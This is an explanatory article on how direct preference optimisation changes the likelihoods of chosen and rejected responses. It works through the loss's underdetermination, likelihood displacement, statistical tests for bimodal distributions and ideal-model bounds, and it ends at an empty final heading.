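# Does preference training separate good responses from bad ones, or only make the bad ones less likely?

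## What does preference training change in a language model?

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers give the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and adjust its weights so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known way to train directly on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

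Preference training can make a good response more likely relative to a bad one in two ways. The good response can gain probability, or both can lose probability, with the bad one losing more. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what the probability of a response is and which parts of it the training constrains.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and those probabilities add up to one. The vocabulary includes a special end symbol, which closes the response. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens, end symbol included, gives the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x:

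p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y)

Suppose a response has three tokens, counting the end symbol, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09. Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. In natural-log units, called nats, the response's log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Values closer to zero mean more probable responses. A response of 200 tokens at 0.5 each has a log-probability of −139 nats, or a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰, so any particular long answer is very improbable, even an excellent one.

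The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, provided that generation always ends. The model divides a probability of one among the possible first tokens, then divides each token's share among the tokens that could follow it. This continues along each response until the end symbol, and no division changes the total.

That condition does not always hold. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a toy model with two symbols, a and b, in which the end symbol can never follow b. Its finite strings have a total probability of only one third, and the rest goes to infinite strings. They also prove that language models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture, give infinite strings a total probability of zero. So for the models relevant here, the total probability of finite responses is fixed,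 and any probability that some responses lose goes to others.

### From example answers to preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the likelihood of example answers by minimising −log p(y | x) averaged over them. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses become less likely in total, but SFT cannot mark any of them as bad. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why that falls short with a misconception that half of all people hold. Training should teach a model that the misconception exists without leading it to repeat the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

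Preference pairs provide a comparison between responses, which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lacks. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person or another AI system labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Responses written by the model being trained are called on-policy data, but many projects use a fixed dataset written by other people or models. Because the label only compares the two responses, a chosen response can be mediocre and a rejected one can be decent.

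To turn comparisons into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r, and that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 2, its chance rises to about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification in this family of models.

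Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here p_ref is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p / p_ref) over responses sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. In this procedure the language model keeps generating new responses, so any drift towards nonsense appears in its samples, where the penalty applies.

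### The DPO loss

DPO drops the separate reward model, and with it the sampling. It starts from the known exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, and in practice far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, subtract one response's reward from the other's, and Z(x) cancels. The negative logarithm of what remains, averaged over the preference pairs, is the DPO loss. For one pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, it reads:

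loss = −log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that response to the reference model's. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Training normally starts with the model identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.693. The loss falls as the margin grows, and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity.

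Each training step follows the gradient of this loss, which pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal strength. Both pushes are scaled by σ(rejected reward − chosen reward), which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin widens. The formula supports only a claim about the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, because both pushes act on the same network weights and the loss doesn't fix the final probability of either response. Rafailov and colleagues make this relative claim in their introduction. When they explain the gradient, they say it raises the likelihood of preferred completions and lowers that of dispreferred ones, which is a natural reading but doesn't follow from the formula.

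DPO is still used, though less than before. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists several open models from 2025 that used it or a close variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3. He thinks most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. Findings about DPO therefore apply to a common way to train open models, but they may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

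### One prompt, four responses

A small example shows how much the loss leaves undecided. Imagine a prompt with only four possible responses. A and C are good, B is bad, D is nonsense. The preference data contain a single pair, in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. Here are the reference probabilities and two possible results of training:

| Response | Reference | Outcome one | Outcome two |
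|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, chosen) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| B (bad, rejected) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| C (good, not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| D (nonsense, not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.675 |

In outcome one, A's log-ratio to the reference is ln(0.64/0.40) = 0.47 and B's is ln(0.08/0.40) = −1.61. The gap between them is 2.08, or ln 8. In outcome two, A's log-ratio is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 and B's is ln(0.025/0.40) = −2.77. The gap is again ln 8.

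With β at 0.1, both outcomes have a margin of 0.208 and a loss of about 0.595, down from 0.693. Changing β keeps the two outcomes equal, since it only rescales the same gap in both. But the reference model gives a good answer half the time, while the model in outcome one does so 78% of the time. The model in outcome two gives a good answer only 30% of the time and produces nonsense on two tries out of three.

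Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that shifting the log-probabilities of both responses by the same constant leaves the DPO loss unchanged, which they call likelihood underdetermination. In outcome two, the log-probabilities of A and B are both 1.16 nats lower than in outcome one, and the probability they lost, plus 0.04 from C, has moved to D. The loss has no term for C or D, so it is the same for both outcomes.

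Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-3DPO* that each pair has two unknown probabilities, but minimising the loss gives only one equation. They use a slightly softened version of the loss, which reaches its minimum at a finite margin. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the other, and the loss is at its minimum whenever the preferred response is exactly 20 times as probable as the other. The probabilities could both rise, to 0.4 and 0.02, or both fall, to 0.004 and 0.0002, and the loss would still be at its minimum.

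They also note that two probabilities in a fixed ratio can rise only until they sum to one, but can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In the four-response example, A can rise no higher than 0.889 at this loss, with B at 0.111 and C and D at zero, but A and B can both keep falling towards zero without changing the loss.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of outcome two. There are three responses. The reference model splits its probability between the first two, and the first is labelled as better than the second. A model that gives 0.1 to the preferred response, nothing to the rejected one and 0.9 to the third minimises the DPO loss. The RLHF objective rules this model out, because the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. A real language model gives every token some probability, but the effect does not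 need an exact zero. In the paper's experiment with a small network trained on eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extend the point to whole datasets. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response independently. The lowest possible loss then requires only that rejected responses get zero probability and chosen ones get more than zero. A model can meet this condition while putting nearly all its probability on responses absent from the data. They argue that changing β affects how fast training approaches such a model, but not which models achieve the lowest loss.

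All of this concerns what the loss permits, and it gives no reason to expect outcome two over outcome one. Real training also stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. The outcome depends on the model's starting point, the data and how weight updates for one response affect others, so it has to be measured.

### The two answers in dispute

One answer is that preference training sorts responses into two groups. Good responses keep or gain probability, bad ones lose it, and a plot of the trained model's likelihoods shows two separate clusters. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal case for a single pair as one where the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. To truly sort responses, training would also have to make good responses outside the data more likely and bad ones less likely.

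The rival answer is that training only downweights, meaning that it lowers the probability of bad responses without raising that of good ones. Outcome two fits this description, since B's probability falls sixteenfold, A's halves and C's stays the same. The supporting measurements, nearly all from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, often show chosen and rejected responses losing probability together. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this pattern likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

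A model may not fit either answer cleanly. Both responses in a pair can become more likely, as with the 0.4 and 0.02 in Asadi and colleagues. Chosen responses can also become more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, in which case the average describes few of them. Outcome one doesn't fit cleanly either. The model gets much better, and A and B move in the right directions, but C, a good response, and D, which is nonsense, both end at a probability of 0.14.

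## What would count as two separate groups, and how can one test for them?

A distribution is bimodal when its density, the curve showing how common each value is, has two separate peaks. In preference training, "bimodal" can refer to at least four different findings, and a model can show one without the others.

### Four findings that "bimodal" can describe

Two separate groups could appear as two peaks in the log-probabilities of a whole dataset. To look for them, a researcher computes the trained model's log-probability for every chosen and rejected response and plots them all as a single density. This pools the prompts, so one-word quiz answers and essays share the same axis. The plot also leaves out the labels, so it can't show whether a peak is made up of good or bad responses. A model can separate its training pairs by memorising them, so checking whether the separation carries over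 to new responses requires held-out pairs, which the model never trained on.

A stricter criterion is that the density curves for chosen and rejected responses barely overlap. This test uses the labels, but it normally also pools responses across prompts, from either training or held-out pairs. Some overlap is unavoidable. In UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, Yang and colleagues found a pair whose chosen and rejected responses were both "Female." A model gives identical responses to the same prompt identical probabilities, so training cannot separate them. The labels are even less informative across prompts, since a response rejected on an easy prompt may be better than one chosen on a hard prompt.

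The distribution of implicit rewards over the same pairs, usually with the prompts pooled, could also have two peaks. This would be better evidence that training caused the separation, because every implicit reward is zero before training starts. But only differences within a prompt have a fixed meaning, because the implicit reward leaves out the term β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. Two responses to different prompts can therefore have the same implicit reward but different rewards.

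The remaining finding is two peaks in the grades of the model's own responses. A researcher samples responses from the trained model, has people or another model grade them, and plots the grades, either for one prompt or for many together. Two peaks in this plot are a sign that training is incomplete. In outcome one of the four-response example, 78% of samples are good and 22% are not, so the grades form two clumps. A perfectly trained model would produce only the good clump. Plotting the log-probabilities of the model's own samples has a related problem, because a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be sampled. The plot therefore leaves out the responses that training pushed down.

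### How far apart two groups must be

Two groups can differ a great deal without their combined distribution having two peaks. The standard result is that the sum of two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal size and spread has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace this result back to 1904 and give a short proof. A normal curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upwards further out. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each. Both curves bend upwards there, so their sum has a low point in the middle and a peak on each side. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point, and the sum has its only peak there.

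Human height fails this test, although textbooks often use it as an example of a bimodal distribution. In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. If both groups follow normal curves, a randomly picked man is taller than a randomly picked woman about 90% of the time, but the combined density has only one peak.

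The same arithmetic applies to responses. Let d be the difference between the good and bad means, measured in standard deviations. The difference between one random good score and one random bad score has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the good response scores higher with probability

P(good scores higher) = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The table gives this probability for several values of d, along with the area that the two densities share and the shape of their sum.

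| d | Random good response scores above random bad one | Shared area | Combined density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 53% | 95% | one peak |
| 1 | 76% | 62% | one peak |
| 2 | 92% | 32% | one peak with a flat top |
| 3 | 98% | 13% | two peaks, the dip 36% below them |
| 4 | 99.8% | 5% | two peaks, the dip 73% below them |

A score can therefore rank good responses above bad ones 92% of the time and still give a plot with one peak. Just past d = 2, where a second peak appears, the two densities still share almost a third of their area, so a second peak doesn't mean that the groups barely overlap.

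Groups of unequal size need a wider gap between their means to produce two peaks. When the means are three standard deviations apart, two peaks appear only if the smaller group makes up at least about 20% of the data, according to *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023). Under the exact condition, which *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends to several dimensions, a group making up 5% of the data needs a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations. Preference pairs avoid this problem because each pair supplies one response of each kind, but it can arise in a model's own samples, where bad responses may be rare.

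Unequal spreads also matter, and training could easily produce them by pushing some rejected responses down much further than others. For two groups of equal size, one with half the spread of the other, Schilling and colleagues calculate that the means must differ by 1.08 times the sum of the standard deviations, which is 162 nats for standard deviations of 50 and 100 nats.

### Pairs that separate inside a pool that does not

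Pooling prompts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a held-out set has one chosen and one rejected response for each of many prompts. The chosen response's log-probability is higher by 12 nats on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10 nats across pairs. If the differences are normally distributed, the chosen response has the higher log-probability in Φ(12/10) = Φ(1.2) of the pairs, so paired ranking accuracy is about 0.885.

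Log-probabilities also vary across prompts, because some prompts call for a word and others for a page. Suppose the typical log-probability of a response has a standard deviation of 100 nats across prompts. In a pooled plot, the chosen and rejected densities then each have a standard deviation of about 100, but their means are still only 12 apart, so d is about 0.12. A random chosen response has a higher log-probability than a random rejected response, usually from another prompt, only 53% of the time. The combined density has one peak, and a reader would struggle to tell the two groups apart even if they were shown in different colours.

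This plot would have two peaks only if training widened the average gap to more than 200 nats. With a gap of 50 nats and the same standard deviation of 10 within pairs, the pooled plot would still have one peak, even though the chosen response would be ahead in all but about three pairs in ten million.

A single peak in a pooled plot can therefore rule out clean separation by one log-probability cut-off for all prompts, but not clean separation within each prompt. If the two groups are equal in size and bell-shaped with equal spread, one peak means that d is at most 2, so any such cut-off puts at least about 16% of responses on the wrong side. Two peaks don't establish that good responses are separated from bad ones. A dataset that is half yes-or-no questions and half essay requests could show two peaks under any model, trained or untrained, with good and bad responses in both.

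Pooling does preserve averages. In the example, the gap between chosen and rejected responses is 12 nats whether one averages the differences within pairs or subtracts the pooled rejected mean from the pooled chosen mean. Likewise, if a researcher plots the same chosen responses before and after training, the shift in the mean is the average change in their log-probability. Such a plot is good evidence of whether chosen responses lost probability on average, even where it is poor evidence of separation.

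Removing the differences between prompts doesn't guarantee two peaks either. If one prompt had many chosen and rejected responses, the average gap could still be 12, and the difference between a chosen and a rejected response could still have a standard deviation of 10. Assuming that the two groups vary equally and independently, each would then have a standard deviation of about 7.1. That makes d about 1.7, so the combined distribution would still have one peak, with the same ranking accuracy of 0.885.

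Subtracting each pair's own average from both responses before pooling the results distorts the comparison, because it puts half of each pair's difference on either side of zero. The chosen values then have a mean of +6 and the rejected values a mean of −6, both with a standard deviation of 5. This makes d equal to 2.4 and gives the plot two peaks that the responses to a single prompt do not have. With many responses per prompt, the distortion nearly disappears because no single response has much influence on the average.

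### Why a density of margins cannot show two groups

The margin also removes differences between prompts, because it compares two responses to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues plot the density of margins beside their log-probability plots, but each pair contributes only one margin, so this density describes pairs rather than individual responses. If all pairs were about equally easy, perfect sorting would produce a single peak well above zero. Two peaks would mean two kinds of pair, perhaps those on which the model learned the preference and those on which it did not.

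Margins also don't show the direction of change, so outcomes one and two of the four-response example would look the same in such a plot.

Yang and colleagues use "reward accuracy" for the share of pairs with a positive margin, which can differ from the share in which the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and training changes these to −118 and −110. The chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 10, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct, even though the chosen response's log-probability is still 8 nats lower. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score it uses.

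### Response length

Much of the variation between prompts comes from length, since long responses have low log-probabilities almost regardless of quality. For example, a chosen response of 300 tokens at −0.6 nats each totals −180, while a rejected one of 200 tokens at −0.7 each totals −140. The chosen response is less probable as a whole even though it is more probable per token. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the raw densities of chosen and rejected responses will differ partly because of length.

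Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but it can hide large changes in probability. Suppose training makes one decisive wrong word 12 nats less likely in a 300-token response. The model is now about 160,000 times less likely to write that response, but the response's average log-probability per token has fallen by only 0.04 nats. The average can also rank two responses differently from their total probabilities, which determine how often the model writes each one. Implicit reward has the same length problem, because it is also a sum over tokens and can grow larger on long responses.

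### Smoothing and false peaks

Most published densities are kernel density estimates. The software places a small bell curve on each data point and adds them up:

density at x = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h).

Here n is the number of points, the Xᵢ are the data, K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A small h turns noise into peaks, and a large one merges real peaks.

The number of peaks can depend heavily on h. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) applies two standard rules for choosing h to the thicknesses of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, which were printed on a mixture of paper types. The reported values of h imply at most four peaks under one rule and more than seven under the other.

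Default plot settings can create false peaks or hide real ones. Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2020), in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, drew 1,000 points from a flat distribution, and three common kinds of plot, including the histogram, showed several peaks. With 31,000 points from two normal curves, one R package for violin plots hid a second peak that other plots showed. They also found that some plots extended a density past the limits of the data. Plots of log-probabilities are prone to that error, because log-probabilities can't exceed zero and those of short, confident answers cluster just below it.

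Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, report a more extreme failure. They drew 500 points from two well-separated groups, one four times the size of the other, and a standard R function counted 772 peaks. They blame a bandwidth that was too small. A small bandwidth can't be the whole explanation, because a sum of 500 equally wide bell curves has at most 500 peaks. Numerical error where the density is almost zero seems a more likely cause. Either way, an automatic count of peaks needs checking against the plot.

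Small samples are unreliable even with sensible smoothing. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, in which the heights appear to have two peaks although all the students were men. They also cite an experiment that plotted 12 histograms, each of 50 random values from a normal distribution. About eight looked irregular enough to pass for bimodal.

### Formal tests

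The dip test doesn't require choosing a bandwidth. In *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) start with the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the data at or below each value. They then find the one-peaked distribution closest to it, and the dip is the largest gap between the two. To judge whether a dip is too large to be chance, they compare it with dips in samples from a flat distribution. In large samples, this is the one-peaked distribution most likely to produce large dips.

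That choice makes the test conservative, and it often misses real second peaks. In a simulation by Thrun and colleagues with 15,500 points in each group, the dip test typically reached significance only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Few preference test sets are close to that large. The test also assumes independent data points, but two responses to the same prompt are not independent. A dip test on pooled log-probabilities also has all the problems that come from pooling.

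Silverman's test finds the smallest bandwidth h at which the estimated density has only one peak. If that h is unusually large, the second peak is probably real. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that the test detects second peaks more often than the dip test in moderate to large samples, though it can also reject a single peak too rarely. Zhang and Wang give an example with 600 points from two equal groups 2.5 standard deviations apart. A bootstrap test of this general kind, which judges the result against resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.25. They describe the failure to reject a single peak as correct. However, the density they sampled from has two peaks by the two-standard-deviation condition, with a dip of about 13% between them, so the test missed the second peak.

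Sarle's bimodality coefficient is easier to compute, needing only the sample size n, the skewness s (how lopsided the data are) and the excess kurtosis k (how heavy the tails are compared with a normal curve):

b = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))).

A flat distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and users take higher values as a sign of bimodality. Skewness alone can also raise the coefficient. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) construct a skewed dataset with one obvious peak that scores above 5/9, and above a similar dataset with two peaks. They also note that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test, and they advise using it together with the dip test. False positives are a serious risk with log-probabilities, which have a ceiling at zero and a long tail below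 it. The coefficient can also miss real peaks. Two equal normal groups three standard deviations apart score only 0.49 in a large sample, and they need to be about 3.7 apart to score above 5/9.

Mixture fitting estimates how many normal curves best describe the data. A common method fits one, two and three curves and picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For the design with 600 points and a gap of 2.5, where the bootstrap test found no evidence against one peak, Zhang and Wang report that BIC selected two curves. BIC is good at detecting overlapping groups, but the number of curves it selects need not match the number of peaks. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) shows a mixture of five normal curves whose density has three peaks, and 1,000 draws from it look like a single cluster. *Maximum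 Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) notes that in two dimensions even two normal curves can produce three peaks. A single lopsided group can also be mistaken for two, because two normal curves often fit it better than one.

### Using the labels and the reference model

These tests are all designed to find groups in unlabelled numbers. Preference data have labels, so a researcher can compare the groups directly. Comparing responses to the same prompt fits the question best. The researcher would take many graded responses to each held-out prompt, compute d separately for each prompt, and report how d varies. Paired ranking accuracy is a substitute that needs only one pair per prompt, but it can't show the shape of either group.

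Even a clear result from such a test would not distinguish sorting from downweighting, because training can do both at once. Suppose that the good and bad responses to one prompt start out equally probable, then every good response loses 20 nats and every bad one loses 200. The log-probabilities may now form two well-separated peaks, though every response has become less likely. If the good responses had instead gained 90 nats and the bad ones had lost 90, the distribution would have exactly the same shape, shifted to higher values. Telling these cases apart requires measuring each group's change from the reference model separately.

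## Does the theory predict two groups?

The theory predicts two groups only if the true rewards form two groups. In an ideally trained model, each response's implicit reward equals its true reward plus a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. The implicit rewards therefore take two values if every response is either right or wrong, but have a single peak, even with ideal training, if quality varies smoothly around an average. The theory also limits how much probability good responses can gain, and the limit is low enough that chosen responses can lose probability on average even in an ideal model.

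### The ideal model

The RLHF objective is the average reward of the model's own responses, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Since the divergence is also an average over the model's own responses, the two parts combine into one:

average of [r − β log(p / p_ref)] = β × average of log[p_ref exp(r/β) / p].

The quantity p_ref exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all responses to a prompt. Call its sum Z, and let p* be the same quantity divided by Z, so that p* is a proper set of probabilities. The objective then becomes

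β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the rewards and the reference model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. So the best possible model is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

DPO starts from this solution. In the ideal model, the implicit reward is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), which is the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A plot of the implicit rewards of many responses to one prompt therefore has the same shape as a plot of their true rewards.

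This result relies on the Bradley-Terry model to connect rewards with preferences. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a version that doesn't need it, on the assumption that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is then lowest when the model multiplies each response's reference probability by

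(frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

and rescales. At a β of 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. Two groups appear if responses fall into two kinds, one much more common among the chosen and the other among the rejected. If the frequency ratio varies smoothly from response to response, so do the implicit rewards.

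### When every response is right or wrong

Suppose good responses have a reward of 1 and bad ones a reward of 0, as in a task with checkable answers. Good responses start with 30% of the probability, and β is 0.1. Then

Z = 0.3 × e¹⁰ + 0.7 ≈ 6,609, and ln Z ≈ 8.80.

Each good response's log-probability rises by 1.20 nats (10 − 8.80), and each bad response's falls by 8.80 nats. The good responses' total probability rises from 30% to about 99.99%. Training therefore almost completely separates the two groups, even though 88% of the 10-nat gap between them comes from the fall of the bad responses.

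The rise is small because the good responses start with a total probability of 0.3, which cannot exceed 1. It can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/0.3, and the logarithm of that factor is −ln 0.3, or 1.204. In the ideal model the probability of every good response grows by the same factor, so none can gain more than 1.204 nats. The log-probability of a bad response can fall without limit. The table shows the ideal model for several values of β.

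| β | Change for each good response | Change for each bad response | Good responses' final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.58 nats | −0.42 nats | 54% |
| 0.5 | +0.93 nats | −1.07 nats | 76% |
| 0.2 | +1.19 nats | −3.81 nats | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.20 nats | −8.80 nats | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | +1.20 nats | −98.80 nats | practically 100% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the balance between good and bad answers, but it makes the gap between the groups ten times as wide. All of the extra width comes from lowering the probability of responses that the model had already almost stopped producing. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same mathematics for image generators, explains that when β is small the reward dominates, so the model moves far from the reference, its outputs become less diverse and training can become unstable.

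Averaged over good responses sampled from the reference model, the gain in log-probability can never exceed −ln of their initial share of the probability. This cap applies to every training method, including those whose final model is far from p*. In models other than p*, some good responses may gain more than 1.204 nats, but only if others gain less.

Good responses have more room to rise when they start out rare. If they start with 0.1% of the probability, their log-probability can rise by at most 6.9 nats. In the ideal model with a β of 0.1, it rises by 6.86 nats, while that of bad responses falls by 3.14. At that β, the rise is larger than the fall only when good responses start with less than about 0.67% of the probability. After SFT, they normally start well above that level on tasks the model can do at all, so for most prompts even ideal separation mostly makes bad responses less likely.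 Unlike in pure downweighting, good responses still gain probability, by a factor of up to 3.3 if they start with 30% of it.

### Why a gap of 10 nats may not show in the log-probabilities

The trained log-probability of a response is its reference log-probability plus the change from training. Reference log-probabilities differ widely even between responses to the same prompt, because some responses are longer or more unusually worded. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 20 nats within each group and the same average in both. A gap of 10 nats from training is then half a standard deviation. If there are equal numbers of good and bad responses and both groups are normally distributed, the combined density has one peak, and a random good response has a higher log-probability than a random bad one only 64% of the time. If the good responses had started 10 nats lower on average, perhaps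 because they were longer, the two averages would be equal after training.

The implicit rewards of the same responses take just two values, +0.12 for good ones and −0.88 for bad ones. Subtracting the reference log-probability removes all of the variation that hid the gap. A researcher who plots only raw log-probabilities could therefore miss a perfect separation. Pooling prompts also obscures the separation less for implicit rewards than for log-probabilities. When a prompt has only two possible rewards, Z always lies between the values it would have if all responses were bad or all were good, so the ideal implicit reward is positive for every good response and negative for every bad one, whatever the prompt.

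### When quality varies smoothly

Essays and advice are seldom simply right or wrong. Suppose that the rewards of responses sampled from the reference model follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that β is again 0.1. For a response that is z standard deviations better than average, the ideal change in log-probability works out as

3z − 4.5 nats.

An average response loses 4.5 nats of log probability. Only responses more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average become more likely, and these are 6.7% of the reference model's samples. About 87% of better-than-average responses become less likely. The rewards of the trained model's samples still follow a normal curve with the same spread, but its centre is three standard deviations higher. The model has improved a lot, but neither its implicit rewards nor the grades of its responses have two peaks.

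Suppose the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, and a perfectly reliable annotator marks the better one as chosen. The chosen responses are on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the rejected ones 0.56 below. The ideal model lowers the log-probability of both, by an average of 2.8 nats for the chosen responses and 6.2 for the rejected ones. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur even at the exact optimum, because the better of two ordinary responses is usually still ordinary, and the ideal model gives most of its probability to responses better than either.

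The same thing happens with right and wrong answers. If 30% of samples are good, both responses are bad in 49% of pairs, and one of them is labelled chosen anyway. Good responses rise by 1.20 nats and bad ones fall by 8.80, so the chosen responses fall by 3.7 nats on average. In pairs with one good and one bad response, the chosen responses rise by 1.20 nats on average. A falling average for chosen responses is therefore weak evidence that training has gone wrong, unless the researcher knows how good those responses were.

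### The average change over reference samples cannot be positive

These falls are instances of a general rule. Take responses sampled from the reference model, and average the change in their log-probability after any kind of training:

average of log(p / p_ref) over p_ref = −KL(p_ref ‖ p).

This follows from the definition of the KL divergence. The divergence here takes the two models in the opposite order from the one in the RLHF objective, because the average is over the reference model's responses. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average change is zero before training and negative once the model differs from the reference.

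If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, their average changes must satisfy

chosen change + rejected change = −2 KL(p_ref ‖ p).

In the smooth example, the divergence is 4.5 nats, and −2.8 and −6.2 add up to −9, which is minus twice the divergence. With any method and at every stage of training, the rejected responses fall on average by at least as much as the chosen ones rise, if they rise at all.

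A similar calculation limits the chosen responses on their own. Let w be the distribution that they come from. The average change in their log-probability is then

KL(w ‖ p_ref) − KL(w ‖ p).

The average log-probability of chosen responses rises only if training brings the model closer to w. The largest possible gain is KL(w ‖ p_ref), reached only when the model matches w exactly. When the chosen response is the better of two reference samples, w stays close to the reference, because winning a comparison at most doubles a response's probability. The largest possible average gain is then ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats, and noisy labels make it smaller. A model that has gained the full 0.19 nats writes responses exactly as good as the better of two reference samples, and any further improvement must lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

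Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the identity to a common training recipe in which developers first run SFT on the chosen responses and then use the resulting model as the reference. If SFT works well, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward is about −β KL(p_ref ‖ p). This starts at zero and must fall as training moves p away from p_ref. Rafailov and colleagues find no such trend when training starts without SFT on those responses. That fits the formula, because chosen responses written by people or other models can be far from what the reference model would write. KL(w ‖ p_ref) is then large, so their average implicit reward can rise.

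The identity applies to averages over fresh samples, so it doesn't determine what happens on a fixed training set. A model with enough capacity could memorise ten thousand responses and raise the probability of all of them, even if they came from the reference model, by taking probability from responses outside the training set. Held-out responses are therefore the right place to look for the predicted fall. SFT also never reproduces its training data perfectly, so the chosen responses may still have a little room to rise after this recipe.

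### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

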